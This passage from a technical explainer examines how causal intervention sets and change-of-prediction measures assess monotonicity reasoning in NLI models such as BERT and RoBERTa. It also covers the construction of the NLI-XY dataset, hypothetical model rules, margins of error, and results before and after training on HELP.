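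A program generated all of HELP's roughly 36,000 pairs by replacing words with broader or narrower ones from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, or by deleting modifiers and parts of conjunctions. The resulting sentences are less natural than those in MED. For example, the program produced "You have no driving happening" by replacing "experience" with the broader term "happening". *HELP* reports that 146 of 500 randomly chosen pairs were unnatural, which its makers accepted because they intended the dataset for training.

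Rozanova and colleagues turned this material into NLI-XY in four steps:

1. They extracted the context that the premise and hypothesis of each pair have in common. They removed by hand a few pairs that did not fit this format, for example because a pronoun differed as well. Words such as "no" and "every" stayed in the context, since they help to determine its monotonicity.
2. They collected word pairs. The single nouns came from MoNLI, a dataset by Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, who had replaced nouns in SNLI sentences with broader or narrower ones, such as "plants" with "flowers". Rozanova and colleagues added a small number of phrase pairs by hand, including "sentence" with "sentence about oranges".
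3. They marked each term as a singular, plural or mass noun, and marked each slot according to which of these it accepts. This keeps "sugar" out of a slot that needs a plural.
4. They divided the contexts and word pairs into training, development and test portions, and only then combined contexts with word pairs inside each portion.

Dividing before combining matters for probing, the dataset's original purpose. If they had combined first, "I did not eat any ___" could have appeared in training with one word pair and in the test with another, and a probe could have scored well by memorising the label of each context. They also planned to train some NLI models on HELP, so they took contexts only from a part of it held out from that training.

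The test portion contains 5,356 sentence pairs:

| Context | First term narrower | First term broader | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 1,103 | 1,103 | 502 | 2,708 |
| Downward | 1,066 | 1,066 | 516 | 2,648 |

A model can reach about 60% accuracy while ignoring monotonicity. The pairs are split almost evenly between upward and downward contexts, but entailment is correct for only 2,169 of them, so a model that always answers "non-entailment" scores 59.5%. A model that treats every context as upward scores 60.2%, because it gets every pair in the upper row right, along with the 516 unrelated pairs in the row below.

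Recombination also produces odd sentences, such as "All fruit study English". The grammatical markings do not prevent this, and the workers who had checked MED for naturalness never saw the new combinations. Rozanova and colleagues accept these sentences because the inference pattern is rigid enough to hold even for nonsense. In their example, "I did not swim in an Irishman" follows from "I did not swim in a person". They leave open whether a model ought to behave systematically on sentences so unlike its training data.

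### Four intervention sets

Researchers cannot change monotonicity or the word-pair relation directly, so Rozanova and colleagues replace the whole context or the whole word pair with another from NLI-XY. In some sets, the replacement must change the gold label, and in others it must leave the label and both semantic features unchanged. In the examples below, the term before the slash belongs to the premise and the term after it to the hypothesis.

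| Set | What changes | What stays fixed | Before | After | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I*<sub>0</sub> | Context, monotonicity, gold label | Word pair, relation | You can't live without fruit / strawberries (non-entailment) | All fruit / strawberries study English (entailment) | 14,270 |
| *I*<sub>1</sub> | Word pair, relation, gold label | Context, monotonicity | There's a cat on the pc / machine (entailment) | There's a cat on the tree / fruit tree (non-entailment) | 22,640 |
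| *I*<sub>2</sub> | Context | Monotonicity, word pair, relation, gold label | He has no interest in seafood / oysters (entailment) | I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / oysters (entailment) | 20,910 |
| *I*<sub>3</sub> | Word pair | Context, monotonicity, relation, gold label | There are no students / first-year students yet (entailment) | There are no people / women yet (entailment) | 25,960 |

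The first two sets serve to estimate the total effects of the context and the word pair, and the last two the direct effects of *S* and *T*. (One sentence in the 2024 paper swaps the effects for *I*<sub>2</sub> and *I*<sub>3</sub>, but its definitions and tables agree with the assignment above.)

To build the context sets, Rozanova and colleagues drew 400 seed examples at random. For each seed, they searched NLI-XY for every example that had the same word pair, a different context, and met the conditions. For the word-pair sets, they kept the context and varied the word pair. Each set has 400 seeds, and the average number of partners per seed ranges from 36 to 65 across the sets. The before-and-after pairs built from one seed share the same "before" prediction, so they are not independent observations. One unusual seed can affect dozens of pairs, and a margin of error calculated as if the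 14,270 pairs in *I*<sub>0</sub> were independent would be too narrow.

Odd sentences particularly complicate the context sets. "Fruit" and "All ___ study English" are each ordinary, but combining them makes a strange sentence. Replacing a context can make a sensible sentence pair strange, as both context examples in the table show, and a model may change its prediction for that reason. Comparing *I*<sub>0</sub> with *I*<sub>2</sub> partly offsets this if such shifts are about equally common in both.

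Some replacements belong to none of the four sets because they change a semantic feature without changing the gold label. For example, "I do not have any brown sugar" does not entail "I do not have any sugar", and "I do not have any computers" does not entail "I do not have any pomegranates". Replacing the first word pair with the second changes the relation from "narrower" to "neither", but the gold label stays at non-entailment. A model that answers from the relation alone would wrongly switch from entailment to non-entailment, so such replacements could expose the unwanted arrow from *R* to *Y*. Similarly, switching an unrelated word pair from an upward to a downward context could expose the one from *M* to *Y*. NLI-XY contains the necessary material, but according to the 2023 version of the study, these two direct effects are not estimated.

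### Language outside the diagram

Since *M* has only two values, the diagram omits contexts that are neither upward nor downward. MED includes 292 pairs with such contexts. A single word can create both a context that the diagram covers and one that it omits. According to Yanaka and colleagues, the noun after "most" is in a position that is neither upward nor downward, but the rest of the sentence is upward, so "Most people bought a movie ticket" entails "Most people bought a ticket".

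The relation variable *R* also doesn't account for synonyms. "Child" and "kid" mean the same, so "Tom is no longer a child" and "Tom is no longer a kid" entail each other, as they would in an upward context, but none of the three values of *R* gives that result. Geiger and colleagues left synonyms and mutually exclusive terms out of MoNLI because inferences from these do not test monotonicity.

Other inferences follow from monotonicity but do not fit the format. The slot takes only nouns and noun phrases, which excludes the inference from "Every man sang" to "Every man sang or danced". There is also only one slot, which excludes the inference from "Every person bought a movie ticket" to "Every young person bought a ticket". The hypothesis narrows "person" and broadens "movie ticket", so the two sentences do not share a context in the required sense.

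The merging of neutral and contradiction removes a further distinction, which the diagram of Doan and colleagues restores for simple negation. Their examples consist of an assumption and a claim, each of which affirms or denies an event. Let *p*<sub>a</sub> and *p*<sub>c</sub> be +1 if the assumption and the claim are affirmative and −1 if they are negated, and let *m* be 1 if both have the same subject, verb and object and 0 otherwise. The answer depends on

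*r* = *m* × *p*<sub>a</sub> × *p*<sub>c</sub>,

where 1 means that the claim is true, −1 that it is false and 0 that its truth is unknown. If John did not visit a certain place, the claim that he visited it has *r* = 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 and is false. The claim that he visited a different place has *m* = 0, so its truth is unknown. A two-label scheme would call both of these non-entailments.

This diagram does not account for broader and narrower terms, because it requires the two events to match exactly. "I did not eat any fruit" contradicts "I ate some raspberries", but the formula would treat fruit and raspberries as different objects and return "unknown". NLI-XY also excludes the pair, because the two sentences have different contexts.

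## How total and direct effects are computed and what they identify

Each effect in the NLI studies is the share of before-and-after pairs on which the model's prediction changes. Rozanova and colleagues adapted these measures from Stolfo and colleagues, who designed them for arithmetic. The results are easy to misread because a prediction can change without becoming correct, and replacing a context changes more than its monotonicity.

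### The measures for arithmetic problems

Stolfo and colleagues write *T* for the template of a problem, *S* for its surface form, *O* for its operations, *N* for the operands (the numbers) and *G* for the correct result. Given a problem, a model assigns a probability to each whole number up to 300, and the most probable number is its prediction *R*.

An intervention replaces the operands or the template. Let *P* be the model's probability distribution before the intervention and *P*′ the distribution after it. The effect of one intervention is a distance δ(*P*, *P*′), and the causal effects are averages of this distance:

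TCE(*N* on *R*) = E[δ(*P*, *P*′)], drawing the new operands from all allowed operands;

DCE(*N* → *R*) = E[δ(*P*, *P*′)], drawing the new operands only from those that give the same result *G*.

The effects of the text have the same form. For the TCE of the template, the new template may involve a different operation, and for the DCE of the surface form, it must involve the same one. These shortened examples come from the study:

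| Effect | Before | After | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCE(*N* on *R*) | Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends | Ruby shares 35 candies among 5 friends | 3, then 7 |
| DCE(*N* → *R*) | A school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each | A school has 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each | 130 both times |
| TCE(*T* on *R*) | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles; how many has Charles? | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6; how many has she? | 17, then 29 |
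| DCE(*S* → *R*) | A shop orders 6 cases of 17 T-shirts | 17 friends each need 6 tickets for a ride | 102 both times |

As written, the formula for TCE(*N* on *R*) allows new operands that leave the result unchanged, but in the experiments the researchers chose operands that changed it. The NLI studies keep this restriction.

Stolfo and colleagues use two distances. The simpler one is the change of prediction, which is 1 if the most probable number differs before and after, and 0 if it does not. The other is the relative change in confidence. Let *g* be the correct result before the intervention and *g*′ the correct result after it. Then

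δ<sub>rcc</sub> = ½ [ (*P*(*g*) − *P*′(*g*)) / *P*′(*g*) + (*P*′(*g*′) − *P*(*g*′)) / *P*(*g*′) ].

Suppose the new numbers in Ruby's problem lower a model's probability for 3 from 0.6 to 0.1 and raise its probability for 7 from 0.05 to 0.5. The two fractions are 5 and 9, and the distance is their average, 7. If the correct result stays the same, the formula simplifies to (*P*(*g*) − *P*′(*g*))² / (2*P*(*g*)*P*′(*g*)). A change between 0.4 and 0.8 in either direction then gives 0.25. The measure has no upper limit, and one very small denominator can dominate an average. It can also be negative when a model moves probability in the wrong direction, so it is not strictly a distance.

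Measuring effects by relative change in confidence and by change of prediction can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. By confidence, the total effect of the operands was 30 times the direct effect for the open model GPT-J-6B and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX, also open. Yet these models' predictions changed almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. Presumably the models gave the new correct number more probability, but not enough to make it their prediction. For the GPT-3 Davinci models, the direct effect was large when measured by confidence but small when measured by change of prediction, probably because their answers stayed the same while the probabilities of those answers varied.

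A direct effect can depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. In the study, the change-of-prediction DCE of the operands for GPT-3 Davinci-003, a model from 2022, was 0.17 on problems with two operands and 0.87 on problems with three. Stolfo and colleagues interpret the increase as a loss of robustness. It also implies a loss of accuracy, because a model that is right both times cannot change its answer when the correct result stays the same. Davinci-003 was therefore right on both problems in at most 13% of the three-operand pairs. In the other pairs, it may have been right once, or it may have moved from one wrong number to another. *Chartographer* (2026), a test of how models read altered charts, separates such cases by counting how often a model repeats an answer that is now wrong and how often it switches to a new answer that is also wrong.

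### The measures for NLI

For NLI, Rozanova and colleagues use only the change of prediction. An example *n* consists of a context, a word pair, their semantic features and a gold label. Let *y* be the more probable of the two labels for *n*, and *y*′ the more probable label for the altered example *n*′. Then

CP(*n*, *n*′) = 1 if *y* ≠ *y*′, and 0 if *y* = *y*′.

For an intervention set *I* with |*I*| pairs, the estimated effect is

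(1/|*I*|) Σ CP(*n*, *n*′),

where the sum runs over all pairs in the set. The same formula gives all four effects, and only the intervention set differs:

| Effect | Set | What changes | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCE(*C* on *Y*) | *I*<sub>0</sub> | Context and gold label | 1 |
| TCE(*W* on *Y*) | *I*<sub>1</sub> | Word pair and gold label | 1 |
| DCE(*S* → *Y*) | *I*<sub>2</sub> | Wording of the context only | 0 |
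| DCE(*T* → *Y*) | *I*<sub>3</sub> | Words in the pair only | 0 |

If the predicted label changes on 30 of 100 pairs in *I*<sub>0</sub>, the TCE of the context is 0.3. Only the label counts, so a fall in the probability of entailment from 0.51 to 0.49 has the same weight as a fall from 0.99 to 0.01. The measure is easy to apply because it requires only the model's answers, not the probabilities that the confidence measure requires. For GPT-3, Stolfo and colleagues had to approximate some of those probabilities because OpenAI's interface returned only the most likely tokens.

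In 2023, Rozanova and colleagues defined the total effect differently, as the expected prediction after the intervention minus the expected prediction before it. Because this difference is signed, opposite changes cancel. With entailment as 1 and non-entailment as 0, the prediction of a model that follows the correct rule changes by −1 on pairs that begin as entailments and by +1 on pairs that begin as non-entailments. Among the NLI-XY test examples where one term of the word pair is narrower than the other, exactly half are entailments. The signed effect of the context would therefore be close to zero for a perfect model, as it is for a model that never changes its answer.

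The 2024 paper replaced the signed difference with the change-of-prediction rate because the researchers actually use that rate to calculate the effects. The values for word pairs are identical in both versions, so the correction changes the definition but not the results.

### The effect that no edit can isolate

The effect of most interest is how a context influences the prediction through its monotonicity. No edit can isolate this effect, because changing a context's monotonicity also changes its wording. Researchers can isolate the effect of wording much more easily, by substituting another context with the same monotonicity.

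Pearl describes this asymmetry in general terms. Holding a mediator fixed blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct effect. The direct path can't be blocked this way because it is a single arrow, with no variable on it to hold fixed. In the NLI diagram, the unwanted path contains a variable, *S*, so a researcher could block it in theory by holding *S* fixed, but not with real sentences.

Rozanova and colleagues therefore compare the TCE of the context with the DCE of its surface form. If the prediction changes often when the gold label changes but rarely when only the wording does, wording alone is less likely to explain the changes. If the two rates are similar, replacing the context affects the prediction about equally whether or not the gold label changes. Stolfo and colleagues tested this reasoning by deleting the question from their arithmetic problems, so that a model could only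 guess. The two effects became roughly equal, as expected.

### Six imaginary models

Calculating the four effects for models whose rules are known shows what the comparison can miss. The values below assume the same proportions of contexts and word pairs as in the NLI-XY test portion.

| Rule | TCE of context | DCE of context wording | TCE of word pair | DCE of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
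| Exact inverse of the correct rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "non-entailment" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat every context as upward | 0 | 0 | about 0.84 | 0 |
| "Entailment" if and only if the context is upward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent guessing, "entailment" at rate *q* | 2*q*(1 − *q*) | 2*q*(1 − *q*) | 2*q*(1 − *q*) | 2*q*(1 − *q*) |

The inverse rule gets every question wrong, but all four of its effects are ideal. The constant answer has two ideal direct effects because its prediction never changes.

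A model that treats every context as upward bases its predictions on the word-pair relation alone. Replacing the context never changes its prediction, so its context TCE is 0. Its word-pair TCE is below 1 because, in downward contexts, replacing the word pair sometimes changes the correct label but not the prediction. For example, "I do not have any fruit" entails "I do not have any raspberries", but "I do not have any computers" does not entail "I do not have any pomegranates". The first term is not narrower than the second in either pair, so the model predicts "non-entailment" for both.

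The fifth model ignores the word pair and answers "entailment" exactly when the context is upward. The model's prediction therefore changes for every pair in *I*<sub>0</sub>, where monotonicity switches, and for no pair in *I*<sub>2</sub>, where it stays the same. The context effects alone would make it look like a perfect reasoner. In the diagram, it uses the unwanted arrow from *M* to *Y*, which neither context effect distinguishes from the wanted route.

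If a model guesses "entailment" with probability *q*, its prediction changes from "entailment" to "non-entailment" with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and the reverse change is equally likely. The total probability of a change is 2*q*(1 − *q*), whether or not the gold label changes. All four effects are 0.5 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.18 at *q* = 0.1. A model that guesses but seldom answers "entailment" can therefore have a low DCE, so researchers should compare the DCE with 2*q*(1 − *q*), using the model's own entailment rate as *q*. A trained model with fixed parameters does not guess at random, but its answers can follow the same pattern if they depend on incidental details of wording.

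### Changed answers and right answers

The inverse rule succeeds because of a simple fact about two-label tasks. Take a pair whose gold label changes. If the model changes its prediction and its "before" answer was right, its "after" answer is right too. If it changes its prediction and its "before" answer was wrong, its "after" answer is also wrong. If it repeats its answer, it is right exactly once. On label-changing pairs, therefore,

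TCE = share of pairs with both answers right + share with both answers wrong.

When the gold label stays the same, a changed prediction means that exactly one answer is right, so

DCE = share of pairs with exactly one answer right.

Neither statement holds with three labels, since a model can then move from a wrong label to another wrong label.

The both-right rate resolves the ambiguity. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can tell original images from edited ones, calls it pair accuracy and reports it with the three other possible outcomes. Let *a* and *a*′ be a model's accuracies on the "before" and "after" examples of an intervention set, and let *b* be its both-right rate. The share with both answers wrong is then 1 − *a* − *a*′ + *b*, and it follows that

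*b* = (TCE + *a* + *a*′ − 1)/2 on label-changing pairs;

*b* = (*a* + *a*′ − DCE)/2 on label-preserving pairs.

Anyone who reports a change-of-prediction rate can calculate the both-right rate from the same answers. The accuracies must come from the intervention set, because its mix of examples differs from the full test set's. For example, *I*<sub>0</sub> contains no unrelated word pairs, because changing the context never changes their gold label.

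| Rule | Accuracy on NLI-XY | Both right when the context changes the label | Both right when the word pair changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Exact inverse | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always "non-entailment" | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Treat every context as upward | 60.2% | 0 | about 0.5 |
| "Entailment" if and only if upward | 50.1% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guessing at *q* = 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

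These figures separate all six models. The fifth is right on both examples when the first term is narrower and wrong on both when it is broader, so it has a perfect context TCE of 1 even though half its answers are wrong. The first table is still needed, because the constant answer and the upward-only reading of contexts have almost equal accuracy. The word-pair results show that the upward-only reading responds to meaning, while the constant answer does not.

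Even without accuracy figures, a low TCE or a high DCE shows that the model makes errors. A context TCE of 0.3 means that the model gets exactly one answer wrong in 70% of the pairs, so at least 35% of its answers on that set are wrong. Similarly, a DCE of 0.3 implies that at least 15% are wrong. A high TCE and a low DCE, however, are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Wrong answers can be very stable. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measured whether models acting as judges kept their answers when the wording changed but the meaning did not. Of 2,014 errors, 1,213 (60%) were on items with highly consistent answers. A DCE close to zero would not reveal such errors.

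How much the both-right rate adds to ordinary accuracy depends on how accurate the model is. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four large language models as hate speech classifiers on 2,046 pairs of related statements. The both-right rate differed by at most 0.008 from the product of the two accuracies, which is the rate expected if errors on the two statements were independent. They conclude that the both-right rate is largely redundant, but their models were more than 95% accurate, which leaves little room for a difference. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, point out that accuracy limits the possible both-right rates. The rate must be between 92% and 96% for a model with 96% accuracy, but can be anywhere from 20% to 60% for one with 60% accuracy, which is about the level of the two shortcuts above.

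Johnson and Marasović also give a case in which similar both-right rates have different meanings. A grammatical parser was right on both members of 17.3% of its pairs, and a reading-comprehension model on 17.6%. If errors were independent, the parser's accuracy of 55.3% would have produced a rate of about 31%, and the reading model's accuracy of 40.1% a rate of 16%. The parser was much less consistent than its accuracy suggests. *TimeLitmus* (2026), a test of predictions about time series, reports the difference between the observed rate and the rate expected from independent errors. On label-changing pairs in a two-label task, a strongly negative difference is a sign that the model tends to repeat one answer.

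### How the estimates differ from Pearl's effects

The terms "total" and "direct" come from Pearl's definitions, but the NLI quantities differ from them. Pearl's total effect compares two averages and can be positive or negative. The NLI quantities are change-of-prediction rates, which average the absolute difference |*y*′ − *y*| over individual pairs, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Measuring such a rate requires observing both outcomes for the same individual, which is possible with a model but not in a clinical trial.

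The NLI version of the total effect also covers only interventions that change the gold label, so "sensitivity to label-changing replacements" would be a more exact name than "total causal effect". If researchers randomly replaced the context of a word pair such as "fruit" and "raspberries", and half of the available contexts had the opposite monotonicity, the prediction would change at a rate of ½ TCE + ½ DCE. For a model that follows the correct rule, this rate is 0.5, although its restricted TCE is 1.

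The differences are greater for the direct effect. To measure a controlled direct effect, Pearl sets the mediator to a chosen value and then varies the cause freely. Rozanova and colleagues can only choose a new context that already has the same monotonicity, upward or downward, as the original. The wording that separates upward from downward contexts, such as "not" or "no", therefore varies less in these comparisons than in *I*<sub>0</sub>.

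Imagine a model that has a list of negative words. It treats a context as downward if the context contains one of them and as upward otherwise, and then combines this with the word-pair relation correctly. Suppose that the list gives the right monotonicity for 90% of the upward contexts and 90% of the downward ones. For word pairs in which one term is narrower, the prediction changes exactly when the list assigns the two contexts to different classes. On label-changing pairs this happens when the list is right about both contexts or wrong about both:

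TCE = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

On label-preserving pairs it happens when the list is wrong about exactly one:

DCE = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The model produces these values by checking only for listed words, even though they look like evidence of good sensitivity to monotonicity. If the list classified every context in the dataset correctly, the model's TCE would be 1 and its DCE 0. Comparing the two effects cannot separate monotonicity from a surface cue that always varies with it in the data. Contexts that break this correlation are therefore especially valuable. For example, "All ___ study English" is downward but has no negative word, and "You can't live without ___" is upward but has two negative words.

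A model that analyses the grammar of each context and counts the reversals, but makes a mistake in 10% of cases, would also have a TCE of 0.82 and a DCE of 0.18. Its direct effect comes from these mistakes rather than from a shortcut. Researchers hold the true monotonicity fixed, but the model's estimate of it changes whenever the model analyses only one of the two contexts incorrectly. The DCE of the context wording therefore combines the effects of shortcuts and errors of analysis. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to check which contexts change the prediction, or intervene on the estimate inside the model.

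A direct effect can also depend on the value at which one holds the mediator, and Pearl notes that it normally does outside linear systems. If the wording never affects a model's predictions in upward contexts but changes half of them in downward contexts, an even mixture of the two gives a DCE of 0.25, which describes neither group. Calculating separate rates for upward and downward contexts would avoid this problem, and the intervention sets already contain the necessary labels.

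### Why subtraction does not give the mediated effect

Even with Pearl's own definitions, a total effect divides into direct and indirect portions only under special conditions. Subtracting the DCE from the TCE therefore does not generally give the part of the effect that passes through monotonicity, although Rozanova and colleagues suggest in their 2023 version that the direct effect can in principle account for a portion of the total.

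One of Pearl's examples concerns a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. Assume that aspirin alone does nothing. The total effect of the treatment is a cure. The natural direct effect is zero, because treatment without aspirin fails, and the natural indirect effect is zero as well, because aspirin without treatment fails. Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves the whole cure, although the indirect effect is nothing. The relation that Pearl proves for all cases is

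total effect = natural direct effect − natural indirect effect of the reverse change.

The reverse change here, from treated to untreated, takes the aspirin away from a treated patient. This undoes the cure, an effect of −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In linear models, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The entailment rule is not linear, because monotonicity has no effect on the gold label of an unrelated word pair and has opposite effects for narrower and broader first terms.

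A last hypothetical model shows how badly subtraction can fail in NLI. It follows the correct rule in short contexts and the inverse rule in long ones. In this example, short and long contexts are equally common in both monotonicity classes, and every word pair has one term that is narrower than the other.

| New context compared with the old one | Prediction changes if the gold label changes | Prediction changes if the gold label stays the same |
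|---|---|---|
| Same length class | Always | Never |
| Other length class | Never | Always |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the monotonicity within either length class reverses the model's answer every time, yet the TCE minus the DCE is zero, which would suggest that monotonicity has no influence. A random guesser with *q* = 0.5 has the same two effects and the same both-right rate of 0.25. Only a breakdown by length would distinguish the model from the guesser, because the model is always right in short contexts and always wrong in long ones. Real models are unlikely to show such a perfect interaction, but a weaker one of the same kind would also make the TCE minus the DCE too small.

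Natural effects avoid fixing the mediator at a set value, but the practical obstacle remains. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if researchers can specify how to carry out the intervention. For monotonicity, they would have to give the model the wording of one context together with the monotonicity it would have inferred from another, which no input text can do.

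### Margins of error

The thousands of pairs in each intervention set are not independent, because they come from only 400 seed examples and all pairs from one seed share a "before" prediction. Suppose a model correctly predicts "entailment" for a seed but "non-entailment" for most of the altered examples. Most of that seed's pairs then count as changes. If the seed's wording had happened to make the model predict "non-entailment" for the seed too, most of them would count as unchanged.

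Survey statisticians correct for such dependence with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n̄* − 1).

Here *n̄* is the average number of pairs per seed, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same seed. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative. *I*<sub>0</sub> has about 36 pairs per seed. For an observed rate of 0.3, the 95% margins would be roughly as follows:

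| Correlation within a seed | Equivalent independent pairs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,270 | ±0.8 percentage points |
| 0.2 | about 1,800 | ±2.1 points |
| 1 | 400 | ±4.5 points |

The actual correlation depends on the model, so researchers have to estimate it from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that does this by adding up how far results from the same group deviate together from the overall average. If *s<sub>ic</sub>* is result *i* in group *c*, *s̄* the average of all *n* results, and SE the ordinary standard error, then

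SE<sub>clustered</sub> = √[ SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> (*s<sub>ic</sub>* − *s̄*)(*s<sub>jc</sub>* − *s̄*) ].

On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that fits a model with a separate random shift for each group. This model assumes that results are equally correlated in every group, which Miller's formula does not require.

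Resampling by seed needs no formula for the correlation:

1. Draw 400 seeds at random from the original 400, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all the pairs that belong to each drawn seed, repeating them if the seed appears more than once, and calculate the change-of-prediction rate.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

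Wang and Song use the same procedure for hate speech. They resample whole sentence templates, so the versions of a template about different social groups stay together.

Researchers must also decide how to weight the seeds. If one seed has 10 pairs with no changes and another has 90 pairs that all change, pooling the pairs gives a rate of 0.9, while averaging the two seeds' rates gives 0.5. The published formula pools the pairs, so seeds with more available replacements count for more. Some seeds may contribute no pairs to *I*<sub>0</sub>, because about 19% of the NLI-XY test examples have unrelated word pairs, for which no new context changes the label. If the researchers drew the seeds from the whole test portion, only about 325 of the 400 would contribute any.

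To compare two models, researchers should calculate both rates on each resample of the seeds and take the difference. As Miller explains, the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and a paired comparison removes that shared variation. Pairing could also help when comparing a TCE with a DCE. Rozanova and colleagues sampled their sets for the two effects independently, which they mention as a source of error when the effects are close. Using the same seeds for both sets would allow a paired comparison, although seeds with unrelated word pairs would drop out.

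Resampling fails when the observed rate is exactly 0 or 1, because every resample gives the same value and the margin of error is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same failure for the usual formula and recommend Bayesian intervals for small samples. If none of 400 independent seeds produces a change, their simplest method, which initially treats all rates as equally likely, gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below about 0.75%. The same calculation for 20,910 pairs, treated as independent, would give a limit about fifty times lower.

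Even a margin of error correctly computed by resampling seeds covers only part of the uncertainty, because it treats the stock of contexts and word pairs as fixed. Different seeds draw their replacements from that same stock, so one odd context can affect the results of many seeds. Estimating effects for contexts outside NLI-XY would also require resampling contexts. The margin would then depend on how many different contexts the dataset contains, no matter how many pairs researchers can form from them.

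## What the measurements showed for fine-tuned models, beside accuracy and probing

Rozanova and colleagues computed the four effects for eight models from an older generation. Developers had pretrained these models on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on labelled NLI pairs. Six of the models form three before-and-after comparisons. BERT was fine-tuned on SNLI, while RoBERTa and BART, two larger models of similar design, were fine-tuned on MNLI. Each of the three also has a second version trained further on about half of HELP, the generated dataset in which downward pairs outnumber upward ones by 21,192 to 7,784.

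The other two models had more varied training data. One is another RoBERTa model, trained on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and FEVER-NLI, a dataset derived from fact-checking. The other is InfoBERT, which was trained on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI and led the public ANLI ranking in January 2023.

### Changing the context

| Model | DCE of context wording (ideal 0) | TCE of context (ideal 1) | TCE minus DCE |
|---|---|---|---|
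| BERT | 0.412 | 0.468 | 0.056 |
| BERT + HELP | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.079 |
| RoBERTa | 0.107 | 0.081 | −0.027 |
| RoBERTa + HELP | 0.163 | 0.828 | 0.665 |
| BART | 0.136 | 0.130 | −0.006 |
| BART + HELP | 0.189 | 0.791 | 0.601 |
| RoBERTa, four datasets | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.001 |
| InfoBERT | 0.127 | 0.176 | 0.049 |

No model trained without HELP changed its prediction much more often when a context change reversed the gold label than when the label stayed the same. RoBERTa changed its prediction on 8.1% of the label-changing pairs and 10.7% of the label-preserving ones, so it got both examples right in at most 8.1% of the label-changing pairs. The RoBERTa model trained on four datasets did no better, which Rozanova and colleagues take as evidence that HELP's benefit did not come simply from adding more data.

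HELP training raised the context TCE to 0.828 for RoBERTa and 0.791 for BART. A changed prediction need not be correct, but the HELP-trained RoBERTa labelled 80.7% of NLI-XY correctly. If its accuracy on the intervention set was similar to its accuracy on other pairs with related terms, it labelled the examples before and after the intervention both correctly in roughly 67% to 83% of cases.

The study also ranks the models by robustness and sensitivity. For context changes, it rates the two RoBERTa models without HELP "highest" in robustness and "lowest" in sensitivity. The robustness rating means little, because a model that ignored the context would have a DCE of zero. By the same measure, HELP made RoBERTa less robust, since its DCE rose from 0.107 to 0.163. But if a model uses the context, misclassifying the monotonicity of a random 9% of contexts would be enough to produce a DCE of 0.163.

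The HELP-trained RoBERTa's values are also close to those of the imaginary model that looks for negative words and classifies 90% of contexts correctly (TCE 0.82, DCE 0.18). The two effects therefore don't show whether RoBERTa learned from HELP to work out monotonicity or to notice certain words.

Results for BERT point partly to the second possibility. Yanaka and colleagues trained it on MNLI and HELP together, and its accuracy on MED rose from 44.7% to 71.6%. But its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7% on the 240 MED pairs in which two reversals make the context upward. A model that treats any negative word as a sign of a downward context would fail on exactly these pairs. BERT also gave the same answers when the researchers replaced the downward "few" with the upward "a few", or deleted "few" altogether. Nobody has published the corresponding breakdown of the TCE for RoBERTa.

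### Changing the word pair

| Model | DCE of the words (ideal 0) | TCE of word pair (ideal 1) | TCE minus DCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.341 | 0.350 | 0.009 |
| BERT + HELP | 0.332 | 0.361 | 0.029 |
| RoBERTa | 0.343 | 0.613 | 0.269 |
| RoBERTa + HELP | 0.276 | 0.754 | 0.478 |
| BART | 0.342 | 0.618 | 0.275 |
| BART + HELP | 0.268 | 0.766 | 0.499 |
| RoBERTa, four datasets | 0.294 | 0.682 | 0.388 |
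| InfoBERT | 0.291 | 0.674 | 0.384 |

Before HELP training, all the models except BERT responded much more to word pairs than to contexts, but they were far from reliable. RoBERTa changed its answer on about a third of the pairs where only the words differed and the relation stayed the same.

HELP improved both word-pair effects for RoBERTa and BART. Rozanova and colleagues call this a new finding, because researchers had previously credited HELP only with improving how models treat contexts. Some of the improvement may still come from better use of contexts, because a model that treats every context as upward misses some of the label changes in the word-pair set.

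### Treating every context as upward

The word-pair results allow a rough test of whether RoBERTa treats every context as upward, as Rozanova and colleagues suspect.

Suppose a model follows some rule but departs from it at random, equally often on all examples. Let *d* be its DCE for the words. When the rule gives the same answer before and after a replacement, the prediction changes at rate *d*. When the rule gives different answers, the prediction changes at rate 1 − *d*. The correct rule gives different answers on every label-changing pair, while the upward-only rule does so on about 84% of them. The expected values are therefore

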